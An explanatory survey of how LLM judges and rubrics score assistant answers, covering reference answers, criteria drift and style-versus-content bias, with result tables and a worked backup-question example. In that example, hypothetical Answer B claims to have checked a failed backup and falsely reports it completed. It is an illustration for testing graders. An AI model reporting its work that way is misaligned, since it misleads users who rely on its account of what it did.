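Many requests to an assistant have no single right answer. Lyu and colleagues collected 438 instructions in 11 categories, each with a human-written answer. For each instruction, they paired each of four models' responses with a response from one fixed model, which gave 1,752 pairs. Four people judged each pair without seeing the human-written answer, so their ratings are independent of it.

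The table shows how often a judge model's choice matched the most common choice of three of the four raters, averaged over the four ways of leaving one rater out. The last column shows how often the left-out rater's choice matched the most common choice of the other three, averaged the same way.

| Task | Llama 3.1 70B, no reference | Llama 3.1 70B, with reference | GPT-4 Turbo, no reference | GPT-4 Turbo, with reference | Human rater |
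|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 65.3% | 62.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 62.6% |
| Open questions | 58.5% | 55.3% | 57.1% | 58.8% | 59.5% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 64.8% | 73.0% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 71.9% |
| Extraction | 69.7% | 75.6% | 72.5% | 75.6% | 73.8% |
| Generation, such as poems | 64.1% | 70.3% | 63.9% | 63.1% | 66.3% |
| Rewriting | 73.4% | 75.4% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 69.9% |
| Summarisation | 68.0% | 66.9% | 61.9% | 64.4% | 63.4% |
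| Classification | 66.0% | 68.1% | 62.5% | 68.1% | 69.8% |
| Fact checking | 69.0% | 64.0% | 61.5% | 64.3% | 71.0% |
| Combining several documents | 63.5% | 66.0% | 64.5% | 62.5% | 62.8% |
| Reasoning over numbers | 66.8% | 73.8% | 69.8% | 70.5% | 74.3% |
| All tasks | 66.2% | 67.9% | 64.8% | 66.4% | 67.0% |

Both judges gained less than two percentage points overall. The room for improvement was small, since people agreed with each other only 67% of the time. The older GPT-4 gained 3.2 points, while the smallest judge, another Llama model, lost 1.9. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a judge needs a certain level of ability before it can use a reference properly.

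The Llama 70B results mostly fit the idea that references help when few answers are acceptable. Agreement rose by 8.2 points on questions about a supplied text and fell on brainstorming and open questions. But it also rose by 6.2 points on generation, which includes poems, and fell by 5 points on fact checking. With GPT-4 Turbo, agreement fell on generation and rose on fact checking. Each category has only about 160 pairs, from about 40 instructions, so some of these differences are probably noise.

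Length may explain some of the gain. On questions about a supplied text, always choosing the shorter response matched the raters 65.6% of the time, slightly more often than Llama 70B did without a reference. If the human answers were brief, they may have shown the judge that a brief answer was enough. That cue about style would improve agreement with the raters even if the judge never checked a fact. On open questions, always choosing the shorter response matched the raters 61.6% of the time, more often than any judge model did.

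Another result suggests that a reference may not have to be the best answer available. When asked to choose between human-written and model-written responses, all the judge models strongly favoured the model-written ones. Yet the human-written answers generally made better references for judge models.

### Asking only which output is more similar

Shi and colleagues tested their two prompts with 11 open judge models on 1,385 pairs of outputs from five sets of human preferences. GPT-4o wrote the references. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the output that people preferred. The last column covers 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial, in which the worse output has an appealing tone or layout but doesn't do what the user asked.

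| Prompt | All five sets | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues' prompt without a reference | 73.7% | 67.8% |
| Lyu and colleagues' prompt with a reference | 74.8% | 62.3% |
| RefMatch | 77.7% | 74.1% |
| RefEval | 79.1% | 74.9% |

Prompt wording made a considerable difference. Adding a reference answer to Lyu and colleagues' prompt raised its accuracy by only 2.3 points, from 72.5%. RefEval, which tells the judge how to use the reference, did 5.4 points better than the matching prompt without a reference.

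RefMatch did nearly as well as RefEval, even though the judge is never asked which output is better. This is only limited support for similarity as a measure of quality, because the prompt defines similarity narrowly. The judge must identify which aspects of the reference are essential, and shared words or formatting don't count if the output fails the instruction. Shi and colleagues describe RefMatch as a "semantic and stylistic matcher", but most of its rules concern whether an output does what the user asked, so it is much closer to checking content than BLEU is.

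The result could also arise because people prefer outputs that sound like GPT-4o. Similarity to GPT-4o's references would then predict their choices even if it were unrelated to correctness. The adversarial pairs are some evidence against this, because RefMatch improved accuracy on them by 6.3 points even though the worse outputs were written to be attractive. Both prompts also beat the versions without a reference when Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek models wrote the references. However, leading models may write in similar styles, and an attractive output doesn't necessarily sound like the reference.

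Shared taste therefore can't explain the whole gain, but it could explain part of it. To find out how much, someone would have to restyle the references without changing their content and run the judges again.

The case for similarity weakens with stronger judges. GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge was 86.8% without a reference, 87.6% with RefEval and 84.6% with RefMatch, using references it had written itself. Telling it to look for similarity apparently made it less accurate. Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the open judges, gained only 0.3 points from RefEval, while the weakest gained 8.4. Much of the average improvement therefore comes from giving weak judges a strong model's references, and most judges available in 2026 are stronger than any of these.

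Shi and colleagues suggest that human references can help strong judges too. An expert who had not seen the outputs or the correct verdicts edited GPT-4o's references for 23 adversarial pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged. GPT-4o's accuracy on the set rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, or about five more correct verdicts out of 319. Because the judge had been wrong on all 23 pairs, any changed verdict could only raise its accuracy. Another table in the paper gives 88.9% for the same judge and prompt with unedited references, so this gain is too small and uncertain to rely on.

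Both prompts say that content beyond what the reference contains "should be discouraged". This rule may work well on these datasets, where many instructions are precise and padding is a common fault. But it makes the reference a limit on what a good answer may include, which matters for any evaluator who adapts the prompts. Under this rule, the date of the last good copy counts against Answer A. The prompt without a reference also penalises unrelated information, but its judge compares the answer with the user's request instead of with what one writer happened to include.

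The same paper used its judges to train models. Each model wrote five answers to a prompt, judged them itself, and learned to favour the best over the worst. The table shows scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had first learned to imitate reference answers by DeepSeek-V3.

| Signal used in further training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| ROUGE against the references | 56.4 | 52.1 |
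| Its own verdicts, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| Its own verdicts, with RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 |

RefEval did clearly better than ROUGE with the same references, so a judge model seems to be a better way to use a reference than word overlap. However, GPT models graded both tests, so some of the improvement could be stylistic, as with Chang and colleagues' BLEU-trained models.

### When the reference contradicts what the model learned

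A judge can also give too little weight to the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct references for factual questions with wrong ones, such as another person's name. Each question had two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. A judge that follows its reference should pass the matching candidate and fail the other, whichever reference it is shown.

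The table shows accuracy by that standard on one of four question sets. In the second pair of columns, the replacement was a different type of answer, such as a city for a question about a person.

| Judge | Same type: original reference | Same type: replaced | Different type: original reference | Different type: replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.6% | 64.2% | 87.0% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.5% | 69.7% | 94.6% | 40.6% |
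| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 98.7% | 91.5% | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4o | 96.5% | 59.3% | 89.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 89.3% | 77.2% |

A judge that marked every answer wrong would score 50% here, so GPT-4o's 59.3% is poor. The most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the replaced reference. GPT-5 did far better but still lost 12 points when the replacement was of the wrong type. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones from the same family.

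The drop in accuracy seems to come from what the models learned in training. It almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the reference with the answer the judge would have given. The drop was larger when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly.

Better instructions helped only partly. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o lost 37.3 points when the reference was replaced with another of the same type. A more direct prompt reduced the loss to 22.5 points. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step usually made things worse, although the reasoning version of Qwen3 did much better than the ordinary version.

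Lee and colleagues treat every departure from the reference as a failure, which is fair if the evaluator wants the judge to apply a fixed standard, for example because the reference may be newer than the judge's training data. But if the evaluator cares about truth, it is useful for the judge to reject a false reference. A judge would be right to reject MT-Bench's triangle reference, for instance. The evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether the judge has corrected a bad reference or ignored a good one.

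These results look inconsistent with those of Krumdick and colleagues, whose judges often marked correct answers wrong because the reference was wrong. The difference is probably due largely to the kind of question. A model may have high confidence about who held a famous office and much lower confidence about how to account for a lease, especially when the reference sets out plausible working. Judges may therefore override false references on familiar facts but accept them on specialised questions, where an evaluator most needs a reference and is least able to spot its errors.

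A judge model can't have learned from its training whether a particular backup ran last night, so it will probably accept what the reference says about it. The greater risk is that it also follows the reference's style. Judges may instead resist a blunt reference because they have learned how a helpful assistant usually sounds, but this is a guess, since Lee and colleagues tested only factual questions.

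An evaluator can detect some conflicts by having the judge answer each question before it sees the reference. A person can then check the cases where the judge's answer contradicts the reference. The judge would need the log to answer the backup question.

### Two prompts for the backup question

The reference answer for the backup question reads, "Last night's backup did not complete because the disk was full. I can run it again if you would like." The first prompt below uses this answer as a source of facts.

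> The reference answer establishes two facts: last night's backup did not complete, and the disk was full. Pass an answer if it states both facts and says nothing that conflicts with them or with the attached log. Ignore its tone, length, layout and choice of words. The answer may add true information that the reference lacks, and it does not have to offer help. If the reference conflicts with the log, report this instead of giving a grade.

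The second treats the same text as a model to imitate.

> The reference answer shows how an ideal assistant replies. Choose the answer that is closer to it in content, tone and structure. Mark an answer down if it leaves out part of the reference or adds anything beyond it.

Answer A reads, "No. The disk filled up, so the backup failed. The last good copy is from Monday." Answer B reads, "I checked the backup and it did complete last night. Let me know if you would like me to run it again."

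| | Reference as a source of facts | Reference as a model to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | Passes. It states both facts, and the log confirms the date. | Gains for the two facts. Loses for the blunt opening, the added date and the missing offer. |
| Answer B | Fails. It says the backup completed and doesn't mention the full disk. | Gains for the polite full sentences and the offer to run the backup again. Loses for the false report and the missing cause. |

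The second prompt doesn't specify how to weigh a false report against a good match in tone and structure. A strong judge would probably still choose Answer A because the contradiction is obvious, but the prompt's wording gives it reasons to choose Answer B.

The second prompt is more likely to give a misleading result when both answers are true. Suppose a third system replies, "Last night's backup did not complete because the disk was full. Let me know if you would like me to run it again." Under the first prompt, this answer and Answer A both pass. Under the second, it easily beats Answer A, although Answer A is more useful to the user.

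## Scoring by a rubric drawn from reference answers or typical outputs

With a rubric, the judge model no longer compares answers with an ideal reply. But whoever writes the criteria can still include one of the reference writer's habits, and answers will then earn points for it.

The score is usually the share of the available points that the output earns. If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 when the output meets it and 0 when it doesn't, then for k criteria

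score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

### Ten points for the backup question

Suppose an evaluator draws a rubric from the chattier version of the backup reference: "I checked the backup and it did not complete last night because the disk was full. Let me know if you would like me to run it again." It has four parts, and the evaluator turns each into a criterion. A new output, Answer C, reads:

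> I checked the backup and it did not complete. Let me know if you would like me to run it again.

The table gives its points alongside those of Answer A, which is correct and plain, and Answer B, which wrongly reports a successful backup.

| Criterion | Points available | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the backup failed | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gives the full disk as the cause | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
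| Opens with what was checked | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Offers further help | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Content criteria only | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Answer C scores higher than Answer A, although C doesn't mention the full disk. Answer B gets four points but contains no true statement about the backup.

The ranking depends on the weights. The two criteria about manner together are worth four points and the cause is worth three, so Answer C can omit the cause and still win. If the manner criteria were worth one point each, Answer A would win by 6 to 5. The omissions matter too, because the rubric gives no credit for the date of the last good copy and deducts nothing for a false statement.

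### Three ways to make a rubric

Experts can write criteria directly from the user's request. For *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), annotators did this for 1,147 requests without seeing any responses. Two people worked independently on each request, and a senior reviewer merged their lists into two to ten yes-or-no questions. Annotators could include requirements that the request only implied, such as avoiding jargon when explaining blockchain to one's grandparents.

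That expectation is about manner, but anybody can check the reason for it. An expert could just as easily add "sounds friendly" out of habit. Long rubrics leave more room for such items, and *Xpertbench* (2026) uses 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints per task. Six one-point items on presentation would together count for more than a five-point item on a fact.

A person or a model can also extract criteria from a reference answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models do this for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. In their medical prompt, they describe the reference as the ideal answer and list style among the things a criterion may cover. When the reasoning should come before the answer, they recommend making that an "Important" criterion, worth three or four points. If the extracting model infers from the reference that this order is required,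 an output that starts with its conclusion, as Answer A does, will lose those points. But they also tell the model that the reference is only guidance and may not be exhaustive.

One of their published examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The reference calculates a full dose of 780 milliequivalents, then recommends about 150 for safety. An output that only recommended 150 would get 5 of the rubric's 22 points. It is reasonable to give points for explaining why the doctor should give only part of the full dose, since a reader might otherwise give too much. The three points for showing the multiplication are harder to justify, because the reference doesn't derive the 150 from it.

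In another example, the reference is one sentence saying that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric has seven criteria, and the reference would get only 5 of 24 points. The model that extracted the rubric took most of the other criteria from the question, copying the question's misspelling of "emulsifiers", and added two points for extra examples or detail. A rubric extracted from a reference may therefore reflect the extracting model's idea of a thorough answer as much as the reference.

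The third way is to draft criteria while reading outputs. Readers notice obvious faults and differences between systems, so those tend to become criteria. If every output leaves out the last good copy, a reader may never think to make it a criterion.

In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) drafted a rubric for scoring feedback to programming students, partly by listing problems in the outputs of small models. Two of its ten points are for "Conversationality", and feedback earns both only if it has no lists, greetings or sign-offs. Nearly all the feedback they scored from teaching assistants and a much stronger model got both points. The researchers suggest the criterion may be unnecessary, because it came from problems with small models, which went off-task or addressed the wrong person.

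### Graders who changed their criteria

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals develop criteria as they read. All nine had built products with language models. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to extract up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and write a sentence about each one. The prompt included an instruction not to extract hashtags.

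Participants worked in EvalGen, a tool the researchers had built. They had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked. GPT-4 suggests criteria, and the user edits them. GPT-4 then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as code or as a prompt for a judge model, while the user marks outputs good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the version that agrees best with the user's marks.

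Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing outputs vary on this, they wanted to require it only of most items. Another participant noticed that some outputs turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and wasn't sure whether that broke the rule about hashtags. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said.

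Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that people can't fully settle their criteria before they judge outputs. They compare it to teachers revising a marking scheme as they find common errors.

The Nike case supports the view that reading outputs reveals requirements nobody foresaw. Participants discovered that the instruction was ambiguous only when an output forced them to choose an interpretation, and the rule they chose applies equally to any system. The proper-noun case suggests a less welcome explanation, that graders fit the standard to the system they are reading. Under the relaxed rule, a later system that extracted only proper nouns would get no credit for doing better. Shankar and colleagues observed criteria adapting to the model's behaviour, and they warn that changing the model can cause further drift.

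The study can't show how much of the drift was learning and how much was accommodation, because nobody measured whether the later criteria were better. It was also small and short, and it didn't use reference answers. Participants disagreed about whether EvalGen's checks matched their own grades, giving ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale.

Criteria about manner can also appear when nobody reads any outputs. In a separate test, the researchers compared EvalGen with a fully automatic system on extracting symptoms and medicines from doctors' calls. The automatic system added a check for neutral tone. The researchers chose three criteria themselves, none about tone, and their checks matched human labels just as well as the automatic system's five.

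### Later tests of criteria drift

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) compared the criteria that experts and ordinary users in nutrition and mathematics teaching wrote for three tasks, first from the prompt alone and then with an output in front of them. Five language models also wrote criteria at both stages.

The criteria drifted again. After reading the output, all three groups wrote criteria about features it contained. Experts also reacted to its errors and ordinary users to its gaps, but the models did neither. So both explanations have some support, and the less welcome one applies most clearly to models. The evidence comes from interviews and doesn't give a rate of drift. But the experts often wrote their fact-based criteria from the prompt alone, so an evaluator can collect much of the experts' knowledge before showing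 them any outputs.

Criteria do not always drift. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), teaching experts made no major structural changes to their criteria after using the chatbot they were helping to build. The developers chose criteria differently, by trying one and checking whether it gave different models different scores. This is an efficient way to tell models apart, but it can favour criteria about style, since two equally accurate models may still differ in length or tone.

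People can also learn to reward the wrong features from the answers they read. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators treated dense answers with many references as better over three rounds of grading, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. Standards may also change just because time has passed. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers corrected for this by having each participant rate control ideas in both waves of the study, then subtracting any change in those ratings from the participant's later ratings of AI-generated ideas. An evaluator could do the same by including a few old outputs in every grading session.

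### How well extracted rubrics work

Gunjal and colleagues provide the best evidence for drawing rubrics from references. They trained a small Qwen model on 3,500 health conversations from HealthBench, a test with criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others. The table shows its score after each kind of training.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
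| Judge model's mark from 1 to 10, no reference | 23.9% |
| Judge model's mark, comparing output with reference | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, drawn from reference | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Giving the rubric-writing model a reference added 3.9 points. Turning the reference into a rubric also worked better than asking a judge to compare whole answers, and the extracted rubrics did about as well as human-written ones. An evaluator who already has good references can extract a reasonable first draft of a rubric from them with little effort.

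Differences of a point or so may not mean much, since another table in the paper gives 37.2% for what appears to be a very similar setup. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which gives an advantage to a model trained to satisfy checklists. Style matters much less on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The best rubric method improved on the judge's unaided marks by up to 7% in relative terms there, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. Its lead over direct comparison with a reference was also small on GPQA-Diamond.

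The researchers also tested whether rubrics help judges recognise the better of two answers. They took 3,027 answers that clinicians had approved and had a model write a worse version of each. Judges picked the approved answer more often with a rubric than without one, and most often when the rubric came from a reference. The references were probably those same approved answers. If so, part of this result is circular, because an answer will naturally score higher than a worse version of itself on a rubric extracted from that answer.

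Zhang and colleagues' test is harder to pass by rewarding style. They selected pairs of responses in which the worse one was often longer, better formatted or more confident, along with pairs that tested complex requests or faulty reasoning. Earlier judges and reward models chose the better response only 40 to 47% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Specialised judges that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%. Accuracy was 27 percentage points higher with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones.

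The people who wrote those rubrics hadn't seen either response, so they couldn't have adapted the criteria to one response's style. This is good evidence for writing criteria without seeing the responses, although the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

Model-written rubrics can also miss errors. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples in which a missing criterion leaves a factual error unchecked and a loosely worded one lets a wrong answer pass. For the backup question, an answer that wrongly blamed the network would satisfy the criterion "gives a cause for the failure".

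### Whether rubric graders agree with experts

A judge model might misapply even a good rubric. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared model grades with expert grades on four tests. The tests covered 235 school essays, 48 biology questions, attempts to order DNA through a supplier's software, and responses to harmful requests.

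The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert grade, scaled so that the tests are comparable. Lower is better, and an error of 0.13 is roughly 0.7 of a point on the essays' 1-to-6 scale. In the first method, the judge reads the whole rubric at once. In the second, it checks each criterion separately and a program combines the results.

| Test | Whole rubric at once | Separate criteria | Non-expert people |
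|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.159 |
| Biology questions | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.187 |
| DNA ordering | 0.038 | 0.086 | not tested |
| Harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | not tested |

Reading the whole rubric worked at least as well in every row. Smaller models sometimes benefited from separate checks, which cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology questions from 0.263 to 0.155. The comparison with non-experts is only a pilot with three people per test. Adjusted for differences between graders, GPT-4.1's advantage was three percentage points on the essays and a statistically insignificant 1.5 on the biology questions.

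These results show that a capable model can apply a rubric much as experts do, but not that the rubric is good, because the experts and the models applied the same criteria. Two experts and a judge model could all agree that Answer C deserves seven points even if the rubric were flawed.

### Auditing the criteria

An audit starts by labelling each criterion as content, required manner or unexplained manner. Required manner needs a justification from outside the reference answer, such as a written house rule or an obvious need of the reader. The labeller should first split any criterion that mixes these categories. For example, the researchers behind the "Conversationality" criterion cite experiments in which students learned better from text that addressed them directly, but those experiments don't justify taking off points for a list or a greeting.

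The next step is to ask what harm follows if an output fails the criterion. For the backup rubric, the answers differ clearly between criteria.

| Criterion | Label | Harm if unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the backup failed | Content | The user carries on without a copy of yesterday's work |
| Gives the full disk as the cause | Content | The next backup fails too |
| Opens with what was checked | Unexplained manner | None, if the report is right |
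| Offers further help | Unexplained manner | The user has to ask |

The weights should also reflect the harm. It's hard to see why the rubric should deduct two points for having to ask for help when it deducts three for a second failed backup.

For a sample of questions, the evaluator should then ask experts who have seen neither the outputs nor the reference answers to write their own criteria. Two of Zhang and colleagues' measures are useful for the comparison:

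coverage = experts' criteria that the rubric includes / all the experts' criteria

unmatched share = rubric criteria that match none of the experts' / all the rubric's criteria

Suppose the experts require an answer to identify the failure, give its cause and make no false statements. The backup rubric covers two of those three requirements, and two of its four criteria match nothing on the experts' list. The paper calls the share of unmatched criteria a "hallucination rate", a term that fits only if the experts' list is right. In an audit, an unmatched criterion only needs another look, because reading outputs may have revealed a real requirement that the experts missed.

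Rubrics should be compared by meaning, not wording. *RubricRAG* (2026) found little word overlap between human rubrics and those that models wrote without examples. Showing the models even randomly chosen human rubrics increased the overlap, apparently because the models learned the expected format. Comparing rubrics by word overlap would therefore partly measure style, as it does when comparing answers.

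After writing their lists, the experts can read outputs from several systems, including some that aren't in the test, and propose additions. They should record each addition separately, with a reason that would make sense to someone who hadn't read the outputs. By this standard, they could add "Must not claim to have checked the backup unless it did", but they couldn't relax a rule because most outputs break it.

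The last step is to rescore the same outputs without the unexplained criteria and compare the rankings. On the backup question, the order changes from C, A, B to A, C, B. One question is weak evidence about a system, so the evaluator should compare averages over the whole test and check that any change in rank is larger than the margin of error. *Rubricon* (2026) uses a similar method to compare model-written rubrics with expert ones, scoring the same responses with both and correlating the ranks.

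After removing criteria from a rubric, an evaluator can rescore the answers by adding up the remaining verdicts, provided the judge recorded one for each criterion. A judge that gave only an overall mark has to grade every answer again with the shorter rubric. An evaluator could ask the judge to read the whole rubric at once but return separate verdicts, then check that this doesn't make the judge less accurate.

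Rescoring can also show that a ranking doesn't depend on manner. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) had three readers score six Korean student essays and 24 by language models on 16 criteria worth 100 points. The models averaged 18.35 points more than the students. Spelling norms and suitable register accounted for 8.19 of those points, and every reader gave every model essay full marks for spelling. Without those two criteria, the models would still lead by about ten points. A writing test can reasonably include both, so the audit would label them "required manner" and keep them. But an evaluator comparing ideas should look at other criteria, such as the two for creativity. The students came first or tied for first on both, although the readers agreed only weakly about those scores.

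## Testing a score by changing style and content separately

An evaluator can remove the style criteria from a rubric only if the rubric scores style separately. Similarity scores and judge models that return a single mark have no separate criteria to remove. For these, the evaluator can rewrite an answer's style while keeping its content, separately change its content while keeping its style, and measure how much each change moves the score.

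### Four versions of one answer

The evaluator starts with answers that somebody has checked against a log, a textbook or another factual source, and makes four versions of each by combining right or wrong content with a style like or unlike the reference answer's. The table shows the four versions for the backup question, where the reference answer is "Last night's backup did not complete because the disk was full. I can run it again if you would like." The last column gives the word-overlap F1 against that reference, multiplied by 100.

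| Content | Manner | Answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Matching | Last night's backup did not finish because the disk was full. I can start it again if you would like. | 90 |
| Right | Unlike | No. The disk filled up, so the backup failed. | 21 |
| Wrong | Matching | Last night's backup did not finish because the network was down. I can start it again if you would like. | 80 |
| Wrong | Unlike | No. The network went down, so the backup failed. | 14 |

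Getting the cause right adds 10 points in one manner and 7 in the other. Writing like the reference adds between 66 and 69.

Before scoring, the evaluator needs people to confirm that the rewrites changed only what they were supposed to change. One group marks every version against the specification without knowing how the version was made. A second group sees the reference alongside two versions with the same content and says which is closer to the reference in style. If any of the four versions fails its check, the evaluator fixes it or drops the question, and reports how many questions were dropped.

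The plain right answer still counts as right without an offer of help, because the specification makes the offer optional.

### An invented example with 100 questions

Suppose an evaluator makes four versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, and a judge model that sees the reference answer scores each version from 0 to 100. The table shows the scores for three of the questions and the average over all 100. All the numbers are invented.

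| Question | Right, matching | Right, unlike | Wrong, matching | Wrong, unlike | Content effect | Style effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 62 | 84 | 55 | 6.5 | 28.5 |
| 2 | 78 | 66 | 50 | 40 | 27.0 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 84 | 58 | 80 | 52 | 5.0 | 27.0 |
| Average of 100 | 82 | 61 | 70 | 48 | 12.5 | 21.5 |

The content effect is the average gain from being right, and the style effect is the average gain from matching the reference's manner:

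content effect = [(82 − 70) + (61 − 48)] / 2 = 12.5

style effect = [(82 − 61) + (70 − 48)] / 2 = 21.5

A wrong answer in the expected style scores 70, and a right answer in another style scores 61. The nine-point gap is the style effect minus the content effect, so comparing only these two answers can show which effect is larger, but not how large either one is.

The evaluator calculates both effects for each question first and then averages them. These are paired differences, so each question's difficulty cancels out.

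A bootstrap interval shows how much the averages depend on which questions are in the test. A program draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats and keeping each question's four scores together, and recalculates the effects. It does this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Suppose the standard deviation across questions is 20 for the content effect and 15 for the style effect, and the two effects are uncorrelated. The intervals would then be roughly 8.6 to 16.4 for content, 18.6 to 24.4 for style and 4 to 14 for the nine-point gap. The interval for the gap excludes zero, so the reversal probably isn't due to the choice of questions.

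A judge model may also score the same text differently on different runs. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how much rewording a judge's prompt changes its verdicts, and subtracts the change that comes from sending the identical prompt twice. The same correction works when measuring how much a change in style or content shifts the score.

### Setting a tolerance before scoring

Almost every score will have some style effect, so the evaluator has to decide how much is acceptable before seeing the results. A sensible starting point is the smallest lead between two systems that would affect a decision. Suppose this lead is 3 points, and the systems' style match could differ by up to half the distance between the matching and unlike versions. A style effect of E could then create a lead of up to 0.5 × E by itself, so E has to stay below 6.

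The upper end of the interval, not just the average, should be below 6. Otherwise a score could pass by luck in a small test with a wide interval. The invented score clearly fails, since even the lower end of its interval is 18.6.

The evaluator also needs a requirement for content, because a judge that gave every answer 70 would show no style effect. A natural requirement is that right answers written in a different style from the reference must outscore wrong answers written in the same style as the reference, with the whole interval for the difference above zero.

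Some researchers already commit to a measure or a prediction before testing. *JudgeSense* declared its main measure and a threshold of 0.02 in advance, and reports results only for combinations of judge and task with at least 100 groups of items. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) committed to a prediction, then tested ways of checking 166 answers under 16 combinations of conditions, and reports that the prediction failed.

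### What published experiments have found

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) kept the content of answers the same and changed their layout or length. Five judge models compared markdown answers, with headings and bullet points, against plain prose. They also compared short answers with versions almost three times as long that added elaboration but no new facts. Judges could call a tie, which an unbiased judge should have done. Each figure is the share of verdicts for the first kind of answer minus the share for the second.

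| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it might be fair. But two people who looked at 30 of the pairs preferred markdown only 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for every judge except GPT-4o. The gap is wide, though two people are too few to settle what readers like. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude.

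*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired wrong answers written in an attractive style with right answers written in a plain or hesitant one, using 500 pairs for each kind of style. The table shows how often newer judge models still chose the right answer. In the last column, the prompt warned the judge not to be impressed by citations.

| Judge | Textbook formatting | Confident wording | Invented citations | Invented citations, with warning |
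|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

Formatting had little effect here, although it dominated Soumik's results. The judges and tasks differ, but the most likely explanation is that layout decides the verdict mainly when the judge sees no difference in content. Yin and colleagues' formatting pairs were school mathematics problems, which a strong model can solve for itself. Two leading systems will often give answers of nearly equal quality, and layout has the most influence when an evaluator compares such answers.

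Invented citations led the judges to make many more mistakes, and Gemma 4 did only about as well as chance. However, Yin and colleagues only compared wrong, attractive answers with right, plain ones. They didn't compare right and wrong answers that were both plain, so some of the mistakes could come from gaps in the judges' knowledge.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked LLM judges to mark answers from 1 to 10 instead of choosing between answers. They made 11 altered versions of each of 50 good answers. Inserting factual errors lowered the average mark given by GPT-5.1 from 9.20 to 3.38 and by Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 8.96 to 3.22. Making the answers wordier lowered the average mark given by GPT-4o only from 9.12 to 8.78. By these figures, content affects the mark far more than length does, which is what an evaluator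 would want.

The way they selected the altered versions makes the figures less reliable. They kept a version only if GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave it at least 9, and otherwise sent it back for improvement. This removes the versions whose style GPT-4o scored lowest, so it could hide a style effect. The threshold of 9 also seems inconsistent with the average of 4.00 that GPT-4o gave the factual errors in the main experiment. Perhaps the filter used a more lenient prompt.

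*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full two-by-two design. GPT-4o prepared a right and a wrong answer to each of 2,092 questions. Each wrong answer contained one planted error: an invented fact, a reversed piece of logic, a cautious claim made absolute, or an essential condition left out. The test also included polished versions, and padded versions in which only the wrong answer was lengthened, to about twice its original length. Most of the seven judge models, which date from 2024 and 2025, scored above 90% on most measures.

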